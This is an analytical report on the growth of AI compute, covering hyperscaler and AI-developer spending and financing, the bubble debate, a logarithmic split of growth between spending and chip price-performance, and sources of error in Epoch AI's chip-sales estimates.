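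Demand has at times exceeded supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic couldn't add servers fast enough, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. AI developers often have to order capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Unused chips reduce their profits, but they lose customers if they order too few. If a company expects those customers not to come back, it has good reason to order more than it is sure to need.

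Competition encourages further spending even without a shortage, because developers expect larger training runs to produce better models. Davidson estimated that OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing to train GPT-3 as to train GPT-2, and GPT-3 could do much more. If the next increase brings a similar improvement, a developer that doesn't make it could lose customers to a competitor that does. Developers have raised their budgets accordingly. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

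These motives are hard to separate. Shortages show that customers want more computing than they can get at today's prices, but some of those customers are AI start-ups spending investors' money, which investors provide partly because they expect better models. Revenue from established businesses is stronger evidence of lasting demand, and it explains much more of the spending now than it did in 2023.

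### Spending more than operations bring in

Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment. Epoch AI fitted growth rates to quarterly data from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 and found that cash capex at the five companies was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. The ratio of capex to operating cash flow was therefore rising 38% a year, and on that trend capex would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

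The projected date ranges from the second to the fourth quarter depending on where the fit begins, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter. It also differs by company. On their own trends, Oracle's capex already exceeded its operating cash flow and Amazon's was about to, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, would reach that point in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in 2028. By November 2026, Understanding AI reported that capex exceeded operating cash flow at all of them except Microsoft. If both sources defined capex the same way, Alphabet reached that point at least a quarter earlier than projected and Meta nearly a year earlier.

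This can happen to a healthy business such as Amazon. The Next Web reported that Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, but its free cash flow (what remains after capex) fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

Companies can cover the gap from savings, but they have also raised large sums from investors. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds, according to The Decoder. AI companies, including Google, Meta and Oracle, sold or priced more than $300 billion in shares during 2026, according to a total cited by Understanding AI.

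AI developers have much less cash than the hyperscalers and rely more on other companies' credit. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. For the TPU systems, the financing worked as follows:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease the systems for five years.
2. A company set up for this purpose borrowed against the lease, with plans to buy the systems in about 16 stages as they were ready.
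3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the systems themselves. Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion, the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't support. At the higher rate, interest on the $24 billion would be up to $660 million more a year. Some of the difference in rates is because lenders without Broadcom's support are also repaid last.

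Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' computing power. The deal is good evidence that they can borrow very large sums, but weaker evidence that lenders trust Anthropic itself, because Broadcom supports 87% of the debt for the TPU systems. If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom would lose future sales just as it had to cover loans for past ones.

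Smaller cloud companies may already be short of capital. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck, ahead of compute, when it introduced a panel with executives from three of them, CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, which few companies can borrow without backing from a strong customer or supplier.

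### The argument that this is a bubble

Critics of the spending argue that companies are building far more than their customers will pay for. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) found that four hyperscalers' revenue grew 16.5% on average in 2025, while their capex grew 60%. Their plans for 2026 implied revenue growth of 15.5% and capex growth of 80%. But AI is still a small part of these companies' sales, so AI revenue could double while total revenue grew only modestly.

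A more direct version compares capex with revenue from AI. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach cited a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needed $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its spending. Dubach put actual revenue at roughly $50 billion to $100 billion, or about 15% of AI capex. He also argued that the cost of running models was falling so fast that today's chips could lose their value before their owners finished paying for them.

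The gap has narrowed a lot since then. In the third quarter of 2026, hyperscaler capex was running at $920 billion a year. Soon afterwards, AI revenue was running at $345 billion a year, or 37% of capex, up from 19% a year earlier. Revenue doesn't need to match capex in the same year, because owners expect to use chips for several years and buildings for longer. Understanding AI considers the case for a bubble weaker than in 2025 for this reason, and cites an estimate by Exponential View that Anthropic could cover its costs through 2030 if its revenue grew only 2% a month, or about 27% a year.

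However, Cahn's $600 billion is also out of date, because the revenue needed to justify the spending rises with the spending, which has more than doubled in a year. Companies also have to use their revenue to pay for electricity and staff before they can pay for chips. Anthropic grew much more slowly in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, although some of its customers may have moved to OpenAI.

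Falling running costs could help or hurt chip owners. If each request takes half as much computing but customers make three times as many requests, providers need 50% more computing. Old chips lose their value only if there are enough newer ones to meet demand at a lower cost. The shortages of early 2026 suggest that this had not yet happened.

The cost of equipment reduces profits gradually, through depreciation. A company that buys $100 billion of equipment with a five-year life pays for it at once but might deduct only $20 billion a year from its profits. When capex is doubling every year, most of the cost has yet to be deducted. So another common reply to the bubble argument, that all five hyperscalers are still profitable, is less reassuring than it sounds. The bank Jefferies, cited in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), warned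 of possible overinvestment even though the companies' profits were strong.

On balance, it has become harder to argue that there is too little demand for AI, but the companies' finances are more fragile than they were a year ago. In 2025 the largest buyers could pay for their chips with money from their own operations, but most of them now need savings or outside money. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round and raised $11 billion. If investors lost confidence more widely, chip purchases would fall sooner than they would have in 2024, even if demand for AI stayed the same.

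## Dividing the growth between hardware and spending

Higher spending accounts for about 65% of the growth in compute sold between 2023 and 2025, and better price-performance for the other 35%. Spending accounted for about 85% of the growth from 2023 to 2024, but only 43% from 2024 to 2025, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These shares are calculations from Epoch AI's quarterly data, not Epoch AI's own estimates.

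### Why the split uses logarithms

Chip spending rose 63% from 2024 to 2025 and performance per dollar rose 91%, which together raised compute sold by 211%. That is 57 percentage points more than the sum of the two gains, because the gains multiply. There is no obvious way to divide those 57 points between spending and performance per dollar.

Spending and performance per dollar grew together, but spending's share of the increase depends on which is counted first. At 2024's performance per dollar, the larger budget would have raised compute sold by 63%, which is 30% of the total increase. If performance per dollar is counted first, it accounts for 91 percentage points of the increase and spending accounts for the remaining 120, or 57%.

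Logarithms avoid the problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln(growth of compute sold) = ln(growth of spending) + ln(growth of performance per dollar)

For 2025 this is 1.137 = 0.488 + 0.649. Each factor's log share is its logarithm divided by the total, so spending's share is 43% and performance per dollar's is 57%.

You can also think of log shares in terms of doublings. Compute sold grew 3.1x in 2025, which is 1.64 doublings. Spending contributed 0.70 doublings and performance per dollar contributed 0.94. If one factor falls while the total rises, that factor's share is negative and the other's is more than 100%.

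### How the split changed from year to year

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Compute sold | Spending's log share | Hardware's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.10x | 1.23x | 3.8x | 85% | 15% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.63x | 1.91x | 3.1x | 43% | 57% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 5.04x | 2.35x | 11.9x | 65% | 35% |

"Hardware" here means performance per dollar, so it includes price changes as well as better chips. Some of the 15% for 2024 came from Nvidia selling the same chips for less.

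Other reasonable ways of doing the calculation give similar results. This table shows spending's log share in each:

| Calculation | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 85% | 43% | 65% |
| GB300 scored on 8-bit instead of 4-bit arithmetic | 85% | 48% | 69% |
| No adjustment for inflation | 87% | 45% | 68% |
| Spending growth of only 2.6x in 2024 | 82% | 43% | 63% |
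| Nvidia's main chips only | 92% | 39% | 66% |

The 2.6x in the fourth row is the low end of the plausible range for 2024.

Spending clearly accounted for most of the growth in 2024, but it is less certain that hardware did in 2025. Scoring the GB300 at 8 bits puts hardware's share of 2025 growth at 52% and lowers the growth in compute sold from 3.1x to 2.7x, which matches Epoch AI's figure for growth in newly installed H100e. This match suggests the arithmetic is right, though both figures probably depend on the same sales estimates.

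Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier shows when the balance shifted:

| Year ending in | Spending | Performance per dollar | Compute sold | Spending's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 5.9x | 1.0x | 6.1x | 98% |
| Q2 2024 | 3.5x | 1.1x | 4.0x | 91% |
| Q3 2024 | 2.7x | 1.2x | 3.2x | 85% |
| Q4 2024 | 2.5x | 1.4x | 3.6x | 71% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.9x | 1.7x | 3.2x | 54% |
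| Q2 2025 | 1.6x | 2.0x | 3.2x | 40% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.6x | 2.2x | 3.4x | 36% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.8x | 43% |

Between the first and last quarters of 2023, spending quadrupled while performance per dollar fell by about 2%, so spending accounted for slightly more than 100% of the growth in compute sold, measured in logarithms. By the third quarter of 2025, hardware's share had risen to nearly two-thirds. Compute sold grew between 3x and 4x a year for most of this time because Blackwell chips arrived just as spending growth slowed.

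The two-year split of 65 to 35 would therefore have been the wrong forecast for either year. Hardware's share of the growth rises while buyers are moving to a much better generation of chips and falls once most of them have moved.

The split also depends on what the chips are used for. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that, in Epoch AI's model of AI agents at work, one GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200. At Epoch AI's prices, a GB300 costs only about 1.7 times as much, so a dollar spent on GB300s buys nearly 5 times as much capacity for agents as a dollar spent on H200s, but only about 1.5 times as much 8-bit computing power. Measured by capacity for agents, hardware would account for much more of the growth in 2025. However, Epoch AI's model may overstate the GB300's capacity, since in a test with the AI model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half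 the predicted throughput.

### What happened in 2026

Epoch AI's figures for chip spending end in 2025, so an estimate for 2026 has to use capex instead. By Understanding AI's count, the five hyperscalers' capex was up 118% on a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026. If chip spending grew as fast, and compute sold kept to Epoch AI's trend of 2.5x a year, performance per dollar grew by

2.5 ÷ 2.18 = 1.15

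That is a gain of only 15%, and spending's log share would be 85%, the same as in 2024.

The result is sensitive to the choice of capex figure. Epoch AI fitted a trend of 72% a year to the same five companies' capex, including new finance leases, from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, reports that capex at four of them (all but Oracle) rose from $257.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $496.7 billion in the same months of 2026.

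| Capex figure | Growth in a year | Implied gain in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies, trend to the end of 2025 | 72% | 45% |
| Four companies, first nine months of 2026 | 93% | 30% |
| Five companies, third quarter of 2026 | 118% | 15% |

In 2024, when chips' share of capex was growing fast, the same method would have put the gain in performance per dollar at 2.4x instead of 1.23x. It would have been much closer in 2025, giving 1.8x against a measured 1.9x.

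Payments for buildings are one possible source of error, because companies make them well before the chips arrive. This doesn't affect capex growth if all spending grows at a steady rate, but it raises capex growth when that rate increases. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of equipment in the first year, $200 billion in the second and $500 billion in the third. Each year it also spends a third of the next year's equipment budget on buildings. Its capex is $167 billion in the first year and $367 billion in the second, so capex grows 2.2x while equipment spending only doubles. If compute grows 2.5x over the same period, dividing by capex growth would put the gain in performance per dollar at 14% when it was really 25%.

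*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, discussed the delay. The interviewer calculated that the $600 billion that four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026 would rent nearly 50 gigawatts of computing capacity for a year, far more than they could install that year. But this compares the cost of buying equipment with a year's rent. At Jensen Huang's figure of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, $600 billion would build at least 12 gigawatts. The interviewer was right that some of the money pays for later capacity, but the gap between what the money would buy and what could be installed that year is much smaller than the comparison suggests.

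Companies also had to pay more for parts. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* found that the main complaint on earnings calls for the first quarter of 2026 had shifted from a lack of capacity to soaring component costs. After the second quarter, the research firm DIGITIMES, cited in 聯合新聞網's *四大CSP上修2026年資本支出達7,450億美元新高*, said price increases had become steeper and spread to more components. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reported a record margin of 72% at Samsung, which expected the shortage of AI memory to get worse in 2027.

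Memory prices can greatly affect the price of an AI chip. An H200 has 141 GB of fast memory, which costs about $2,100 at $15 per GB, the middle of Epoch AI's range. If memory prices doubled and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the chip's price would rise by about 8%. If Nvidia kept its usual 75% margin, the price would rise by about $8,500, or a third. If a buyer paid the full 17% increase reported for Nvidia's newest systems, a 15% gain in performance per dollar would have been 35% at the old prices.

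Spending on things other than chips could also explain the low figure. World chip spending equalled 47% of hyperscaler capex in 2025. If performance per dollar had risen 40% in 2026, chip spending would have grown only 1.8x and fallen to about 39% of capex. Purchases by other buyers also complicate the comparison, but probably less. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' share of the world's compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so their purchases have been growing only a little faster than everyone else's.

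But a small gain is what you would expect from the chips on sale in 2026. Nvidia had no revenue from its Rubin generation by July, and by the third quarter of 2025 Blackwell already made up 91% of its AI chip sales by value in Epoch AI's January data. Most of the benefit of moving to Blackwell had therefore already happened. The newer chips were actually slightly worse value for 8-bit arithmetic:

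| Chip | H100e per million dollars |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 68 |
| Nvidia B300 | 59 |
| Google TPU v6e | 229 |
| Google TPU v7 | 199 |

Google's TPUs made up about a fifth of compute sold in the third quarter of 2025 and probably about the same a year later, so a shift from Nvidia's chips to Google's probably didn't raise average performance per dollar much. Performance per dollar at 8 bits may therefore have been almost flat. If so, chip spending must have grown about 2.5x, roughly as fast as US imports of large computers.

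Spending's log share in 2026 was probably between 85% and 100%, at least until Rubin sales began. This estimate is much less reliable than those for 2024 and 2025 because it uses a trend in compute sold rather than a count for the same quarters.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

Growth in compute can also be split into the number of chips and the performance of each one:

compute sold = number of chips × average computing power per chip

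Epoch AI uses these terms when it attributes the growth to rising manufacturing volumes and more powerful chips. The result can be very different from a split by dollars. Nvidia's sales in the January data are a good example:

| Nvidia | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 0.97x |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.78 | 2.30 | 2.94x |
| Average price per chip | $21,700 | $38,300 | 1.77x |
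| Spending | $23.1 billion | $39.5 billion | 1.71x |
| Compute sold (H100e) | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | 2.85x |

Nvidia sold 3% fewer chips than a year earlier, so this method attributes slightly more than all of the growth to better hardware. But buyers paid 71% more in total, and dividing the growth by dollars attributes 51% of it to higher spending and 49% to better hardware.

The two methods treat price differently. When a chip becomes 2.94 times as powerful and 1.77 times as expensive, the first method counts the whole 2.94x as better hardware. The second divides it by the increase in price, leaving a 1.67x gain in computing power per dollar, and counts the higher price as growth in spending.

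The H20 makes this example a little extreme, because sales of that cheap, weak chip had almost stopped by the third quarter of 2025. Excluding H20s, the number of chips Nvidia sold rose 28%, which accounts for 23% of the growth. In the split by dollars, spending still accounts for 62%, so the two methods give very different results with or without the H20.

Buyers have also paid for much of the improvement in each chip over longer periods. According to Epoch AI, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. On a logarithmic scale, the higher price accounts for about a third of that improvement.

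Another weakness of counting chips is that the result depends on what counts as one chip. If you count the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, as Jensen Huang has, Nvidia's unit sales in the table rise by 80% instead of falling by 3%, and they account for 56% of the growth. The split by dollars is the same either way.

However, the number of chips is more useful for some questions. A factory owner needs to know how many processors and how much memory to make, and the price Nvidia charges doesn't help much with that. The split by dollars is better for estimating what a given amount of computing will cost and whether buyers can afford it.

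Published splits are comparable only if they divide growth the same way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes growth in the largest AI supercomputers equally to more chips and better chips, each contributing 1.6x a year. But the cost of their hardware doubled every year, so spending accounts for about three-quarters of the same growth.

### Did cheaper computing cause the higher spending?

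A log share divides the growth arithmetically but doesn't show what caused it. At 2023's performance per dollar, the money spent in 2025 would have bought 5.0 times as much compute as in 2023, instead of 11.9 times. However, buyers might not have spent that money if chips hadn't improved, because cheaper computing makes more uses of AI profitable.

Over long periods, better hardware does lead to higher spending. A GB300 gives about 37 times the performance per dollar of a P100. At the P100's performance per dollar, the compute sold in 2025 would have cost about $6 trillion, and buyers wouldn't have bought that much compute. Without the hardware progress since 2016, most of the spending wouldn't have happened either.

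For shorter periods, the answer depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, which economists measure with the elasticity of demand, ε. If performance per dollar is multiplied by h, the amount of compute that buyers want is multiplied by h^ε, and their spending by h^(ε − 1).

At an elasticity of 1, cheaper computing has no effect on spending, and hardware's causal share of the growth is the same as its log share. At 1.5, halving the price of computing makes buyers want 2.8 times as much of it and spend 1.4 times as much money. At 0.5, they spend less. Hardware's share then works out as follows:

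| Elasticity | Growth caused by hardware, 2023 to 2024 | Growth caused by hardware, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 29% |
| 1 | 15% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 86% |
| 2 | 31% | 114% |

A share above 100% means that sales would have fallen without the better chips.

The chip sales data can't show which row is right, because demand also affects prices. If weak demand had forced Nvidia to accept a 50% margin on the B200, which costs about $6,400 to make, the price would have been $12,800 instead of $37,000, and each dollar would have bought 2.9 times as much computing power. Strong demand lets Nvidia keep more of the benefit of its better technology, which lowers hardware's measured share of growth.

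In a shortage, extra demand may not produce any extra compute. Suppose Nvidia can't make more chips this quarter and buyers bid prices up by 20%. Spending rises 20%, performance per dollar falls 17% and compute sold stays the same. The accounting then shows growth from spending cancelled out by a decline in hardware, even though the chips are identical.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) reported in April that the cost of renting time on Nvidia chips had risen about 48% in recent months, despite growing supply. A company renting at those prices got about a third less computing per dollar. Patel argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. Purchase prices don't reflect these changes, so the split between hardware and spending is more accurate for companies that buy chips than for those that rent them.

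The causal objection matters much less for the surge in 2023 and 2024 than for 2025. Performance per dollar rose only 23% between those two years. For that improvement to explain all of the growth in compute sold, the elasticity would have to be about 6.5, meaning that a 10% fall in the price of computing would nearly double the amount people buy. That is hard to believe, so something else must have caused most of the extra spending. The obvious candidate is the demand that followed the release of ChatGPT.

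The order of events supports this. Quarterly spending quadrupled during 2023, a year before performance per dollar began to rise steeply. Some buyers may have been preparing for better chips, but those who only wanted cheaper computing had a reason to wait for Blackwell.

When Blackwell made computing much cheaper, spending growth slowed from 3.1x to 1.6x a year. Export controls and limited supply held purchases back in 2025, so the slowdown doesn't prove that buyers respond weakly to price. Buyers may also respond late, because it takes time to find new uses for cheaper computing and to build data centres. If so, some of the large increase in 2026 spending could be a delayed effect of Blackwell, and the 2026 split between hardware and spending would understate hardware's contribution.

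## How uncertain the growth rate is

The growth rate of AI compute is better known than the total amount. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip numbers span a factor of about two, so the true sales of one chip in one quarter could easily be 30% or 40% away from the estimate. But if the estimates are off by the same percentage every year, the growth rate is still correct. The more serious doubts are whether the errors change over time and whether peak operations per second is the right measure.

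### Constant errors and drifting errors

If the size of an error in the counts changes over time, then

measured growth = true growth × (error at the end ÷ error at the start)^(1/years)

where each error is the estimated count divided by the true one. Suppose the counts were exactly right at first and 20% too high two years later. Measured growth of 2.5x a year would then mean true growth of 2.3x, or a doubling every 10.1 months instead of 9.1. If true sales had instead ended up 20% above the counts, true growth would be 2.7x, a doubling every 8.3 months.

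This table shows the range of true growth when the measured figure is 2.5x and the counts could have drifted in either direction:

| Total drift | Over one year | Over two years | Over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3x to 2.8x | 2.4x to 2.6x | 2.4x to 2.6x |
| 20% | 2.1x to 3.0x | 2.3x to 2.7x | 2.4x to 2.6x |
| 50% | 1.7x to 3.8x | 2.0x to 3.1x | 2.3x to 2.8x |

Growth over a single year is much more sensitive to drift than growth over several years.

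If growth over a two-year period is estimated at 2.5x a year, the plausible range is narrower than 2.0x to 3.2x. That range assumes that the errors at the start and end of the period are unrelated and that each count has an interval spanning a factor of two. But the same price assumptions carry over from one quarter to the next, and errors for different chips partly offset each other. In the January 2026 data, the intervals for Nvidia's best-selling chips also span a factor of only about 1.4.

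Epoch AI's original count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was much too high, but correcting it changed the growth rate only slightly. After Amazon disclosed its own figure, Epoch AI cut the total by 44%, from 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. The original data had 0.5 million chips in 2024 and 2 million in 2025, which is growth of 4.0x. The revised figures are 0.3 million and 1.1 million, which is growth of 3.7x, or 8% lower.

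Amazon's older chips have the opposite problem. The January data include 1 million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024 and none in 2025, but Epoch AI considers anything from 200,000 to 1 million plausible for 2024. Using the low figure removes 38,000 H100e from the first quarter of 2024, which raises the growth of total sales between then and the third quarter of 2025 from 2.6x to 2.7x a year. These chips are too weak to change the size of the stock much, but they affect the growth rate because the error is at only one end of the period.

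The drift that probably matters most is in the figures for Nvidia. Judging by Nvidia's own disclosure, the model counted 8% too many Hopper chips and 15% too few Blackwell chips. As buyers moved from Hopper to Blackwell, the overcount therefore turned into an undercount. Correcting both errors has this effect on growth between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025:

| | As estimated | Corrected to match Nvidia's figures |
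|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.6x a year | 3.0x a year |
| All designers covered | 2.6x a year | 2.9x a year |

The correction would be smaller if many of the missing Blackwell chips were the less powerful B100. It also matters less over a longer period, because the error stops changing once nearly all of Nvidia's sales are Blackwell chips. If the October 2026 estimate had the same error, correcting it would only raise growth since 2024 from 2.5x to about 2.7x.

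Epoch AI's January interval doesn't cover this kind of error, because a steady drift changes the slope of the fitted line without adding any scatter.

For sales since 2024 in the January data, scatter alone makes the growth rate uncertain by about 9% either way. A rough allowance for drift, of up to 20% over two years, adds a second uncertainty of about the same size. If the two are independent, the combined range around 2.5x is about 2.2x to 2.8x a year, or a doubling time of 8 to 11 months. The 20% is a judgement, but it seems reasonable because the Nvidia correction implies a drift of about 15% in the world total. The correction also makes it more likely that the true rate is in the upper half of the range.

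Even this wider range excludes 3.3x, so errors in the counts are unlikely to explain the gap between the January and October estimates. The estimates differ mainly because they use different starting years.

### Late starts, even spreading and missing chips

The measured growth rate since 2022 is higher because some chip designers enter the data partway through that period. A line fitted to the complete quarters of the January data gives growth of 3.9x a year for all designers, but 3.6x for Nvidia and Google alone. These late entries don't affect the rate since 2024, because the data includes all the main designers by then.

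Epoch AI has only annual or half-yearly totals for some designers and spreads them evenly over the quarters. In its data, for example, Huawei sells 100,000 of its older 910B chips in every quarter of 2024 and 50,000 in every quarter of 2025, when its newer 910C takes over. The computing power of Huawei's quarterly sales therefore jumps from 45,000 to 132,000 H100e between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, although real sales must have changed more gradually. Amazon's figures jump from 132,000 to 286,000 H100e between the same two quarters.

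Together these two steps account for 30% of that quarter's increase in total sales. Total sales grew 43% from the previous quarter, or 33% without Huawei and Amazon. Nvidia's Blackwell chips caused most of the surge, but part of it comes from how Epoch AI divided up the year.

Spreading sales evenly across quarters has little effect on estimated growth over several years. Sales by Nvidia, which reports revenue every quarter, have grown 2.7x a year since the start of 2024, the same rate as the total in the January data. The spreading is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a recent slowdown, because it creates an artificial jump in one quarter and artificially slow growth in the next few.

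The data leave out some chips, which Epoch AI estimates make up less than 10% of the world's stock. This omission skews the growth estimate only if those chips' share of the market changes. If their share of sales rose from 5% to 10% over two years, true growth would be 2.57x a year instead of the estimated 2.5x. If it fell from 10% to 5%, true growth would be 2.43x a year.

The omitted share is probably rising, at least slightly. Amazon's Trainium3, one of the omitted chips, became generally available in December 2025, and Amazon was aiming to bring 1 gigawatt of Trainium capacity online for Anthropic during 2026. If the chips in that gigawatt were no more efficient than Trainium2 and used half of the data centre's power, they would add about 0.7 million H100e. That is around 3% of world sales in 2026, if sales grew 2.5x from 10 million H100e in 2025. Meta and Microsoft have also been expanding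 their own chip programmes, and the start-up Cerebras has signed a major supply deal with OpenAI.

Not every omitted designer is growing, though. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each with roughly the computing power of an H100. It wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025, so it probably sold far fewer. Even reaching the target would have added only about 2% to the world's sales.

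### Retired chips and chips not yet running

Retirements make the stock of working chips smaller than the total ever sold, but they have almost no effect on the stock's growth while sales are rising this fast. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts 3 to 6 years. All the chips sold before 2023 had about 0.6 million H100e of computing power. If their owners had scrapped them all during 2025, the stock at the end of the year would have been 3% smaller and that year's growth about 3% lower.

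If sales grow steadily and every chip lasts equally long, the share of chips that have been retired stays constant and the working stock grows as fast as sales. The growth rate would then change only if chips' lifespans changed. If owners cut the life of their chips from five years to three over two years, growth would fall from 2.5x to about 2.4x. Growth could also rise, since a shortage gives owners a reason to keep old chips running longer.

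Chip retirements would matter much more if growth slowed sharply. If chips last three years and sales grow 2.5x a year, 94% of all the computing power ever sold is still in service. If sales grew only 1.2x a year, that share would be 42%, or 67% if chips lasted six years. Any long forecast that includes a slowdown therefore has to assume something about how long chips stay in service.

The delay between sale and use has a bigger effect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had received about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. The one-quarter delay is an assumption, based partly on how long the cloud company CoreWeave takes to install chips.

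When chip sales rise at a steady rate, a constant delay between selling chips and putting them to use doesn't change the growth rate of working capacity, only its timing. If the delay shortens, working capacity grows faster than the number of chips sold, because more than one year's deliveries come into use within a single year. If the delay lengthens, working capacity grows more slowly than the number sold.

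The running totals in the January data, together with the 20 million at the end of 2025, show how large this effect could have been in one year:

| Delay at the end of 2024 | Delay at the end of 2025 | Growth in working compute during 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.9x |
| One quarter | One quarter | 3.3x |
| Two quarters | Two quarters | 3.5x |
| One quarter | None | 4.0x |
| One quarter | Two quarters | 2.5x |

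Assuming a constant delay gives growth above 2.9x here because it shifts the comparison back to months when the total was growing faster. All the figures are slightly too high because the totals leave out chips sold before 2022.

There is some evidence that delays got shorter. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was bringing hardware into use within weeks. But those times start when CoreWeave receives the equipment. The full delay is longer, because Nvidia can record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, weeks or months before a cloud company receives them. CoreWeave is also only one buyer, and a company that receives chips before its building has power could wait much longer.

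So the 2.5x growth in compute sold is a poor guide to how much working compute the world gained in any one year. It is a much better guide over several years, because the delay can't shrink below zero. If the delay fell from two quarters to zero over four years, working compute would grow 2.8x a year on average instead of 2.5x.

### How independent the evidence is

Many publications give the same growth rate, but most took it from Epoch AI, so their agreement adds no evidence for it. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, repeats the January figure of 3.3x, and The Decoder's report on the first world total used the same data.

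Epoch AI also relied on SemiAnalysis for evidence about several inputs: the prices of Hopper and Blackwell chips, Huawei's sales in 2025 and the timing of Amazon's deliveries. If SemiAnalysis's analysts share a mistaken assumption about the industry, several parts of the estimate could be wrong in the same direction. Nvidia's revenue figures and its statement about total shipments are more reliable because they come from the company itself.

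The output of advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip's processor to its memory, could provide a cross-check that doesn't start from chip revenue. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley looked at how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had divided up its packaging capacity and forecast about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year. Epoch AI's original figure for 2025 was 2 million, which it revised to 1.1 million after Amazon's disclosure a year after the forecast. This is a success for a method that doesn't depend on prices, though it covers only one chip in one year, and packaging happens before delivery.

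Packaging output could also provide a check on estimates for the whole market. But weak and powerful chips can take similar amounts of packaging capacity, so converting packaging output into computing power still requires an estimate of which chips TSMC made.

Satellite images are another independent source. Epoch AI's survey of data centres uses them together with building permits, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If the world's stock was about 28 million H100e in mid-2026, those sites had about 12 million. If the site estimates are right, the sales total could be at most about 2.3 times too high.

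The survey is less helpful for measuring growth. Epoch AI has been adding sites to it, so an increase in its total could come from new buildings or from older ones newly added to the survey. The 44% share also depends on an estimate of the world total, which is the figure that needs checking. Satellite images show the size of a building and its cooling equipment, but the number of chips inside has to be inferred. Epoch AI's first figure for Amazon's two sites was about 30% higher than its later one.

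Power use could give a better check on growth:

growth in compute = growth in power × growth in computing power per watt

In the January data, the total rated power of the chips sold each quarter rose from about 0.74 gigawatts at the start of 2024 to 2.1 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025, which is growth of 2.0x a year. Computing power per watt grew about 1.3x a year, and multiplying the two rates gives the 2.6x growth in compute. If grid operators measured the power used by AI data centres and found it growing by only 1.5x a year, the chip counts would be in serious doubt.

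The published power figures can't be used to check the growth estimate independently. Epoch AI calculates its figures by multiplying each chip's rated power by the number sold, so they contain the same errors as the chip counts. They can also be mistaken for the total power that data centres draw. The Decoder reported "over 10 gigawatts" for the January total, which roughly matches the rated power of the chips alone, and Epoch AI says a data centre typically draws about twice that. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, but its capacity could grow faster or slower than the world's.

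The records for single data centres are at least consistent with the chip data. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity at the largest sites doubles every seven months and electrical power every ten, which implies that their computing power per watt grows about 1.4x a year, close to the 1.3x for all chips sold. However, the chip data are also Epoch AI's estimates, and the largest sites tend to have the newest chips.

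Company accounts and customs records come closest to an independent check on growth:

- Hyperscaler capex was growing about 70% a year, and Epoch AI puts the historical improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness at around 30% a year. Multiplying the two gives 2.2x growth in compute.
- The value of large computers imported into the US rose about 2.5x in the year to late 2026. Chip spending probably grew by less, but each dollar may also have bought more computing power.

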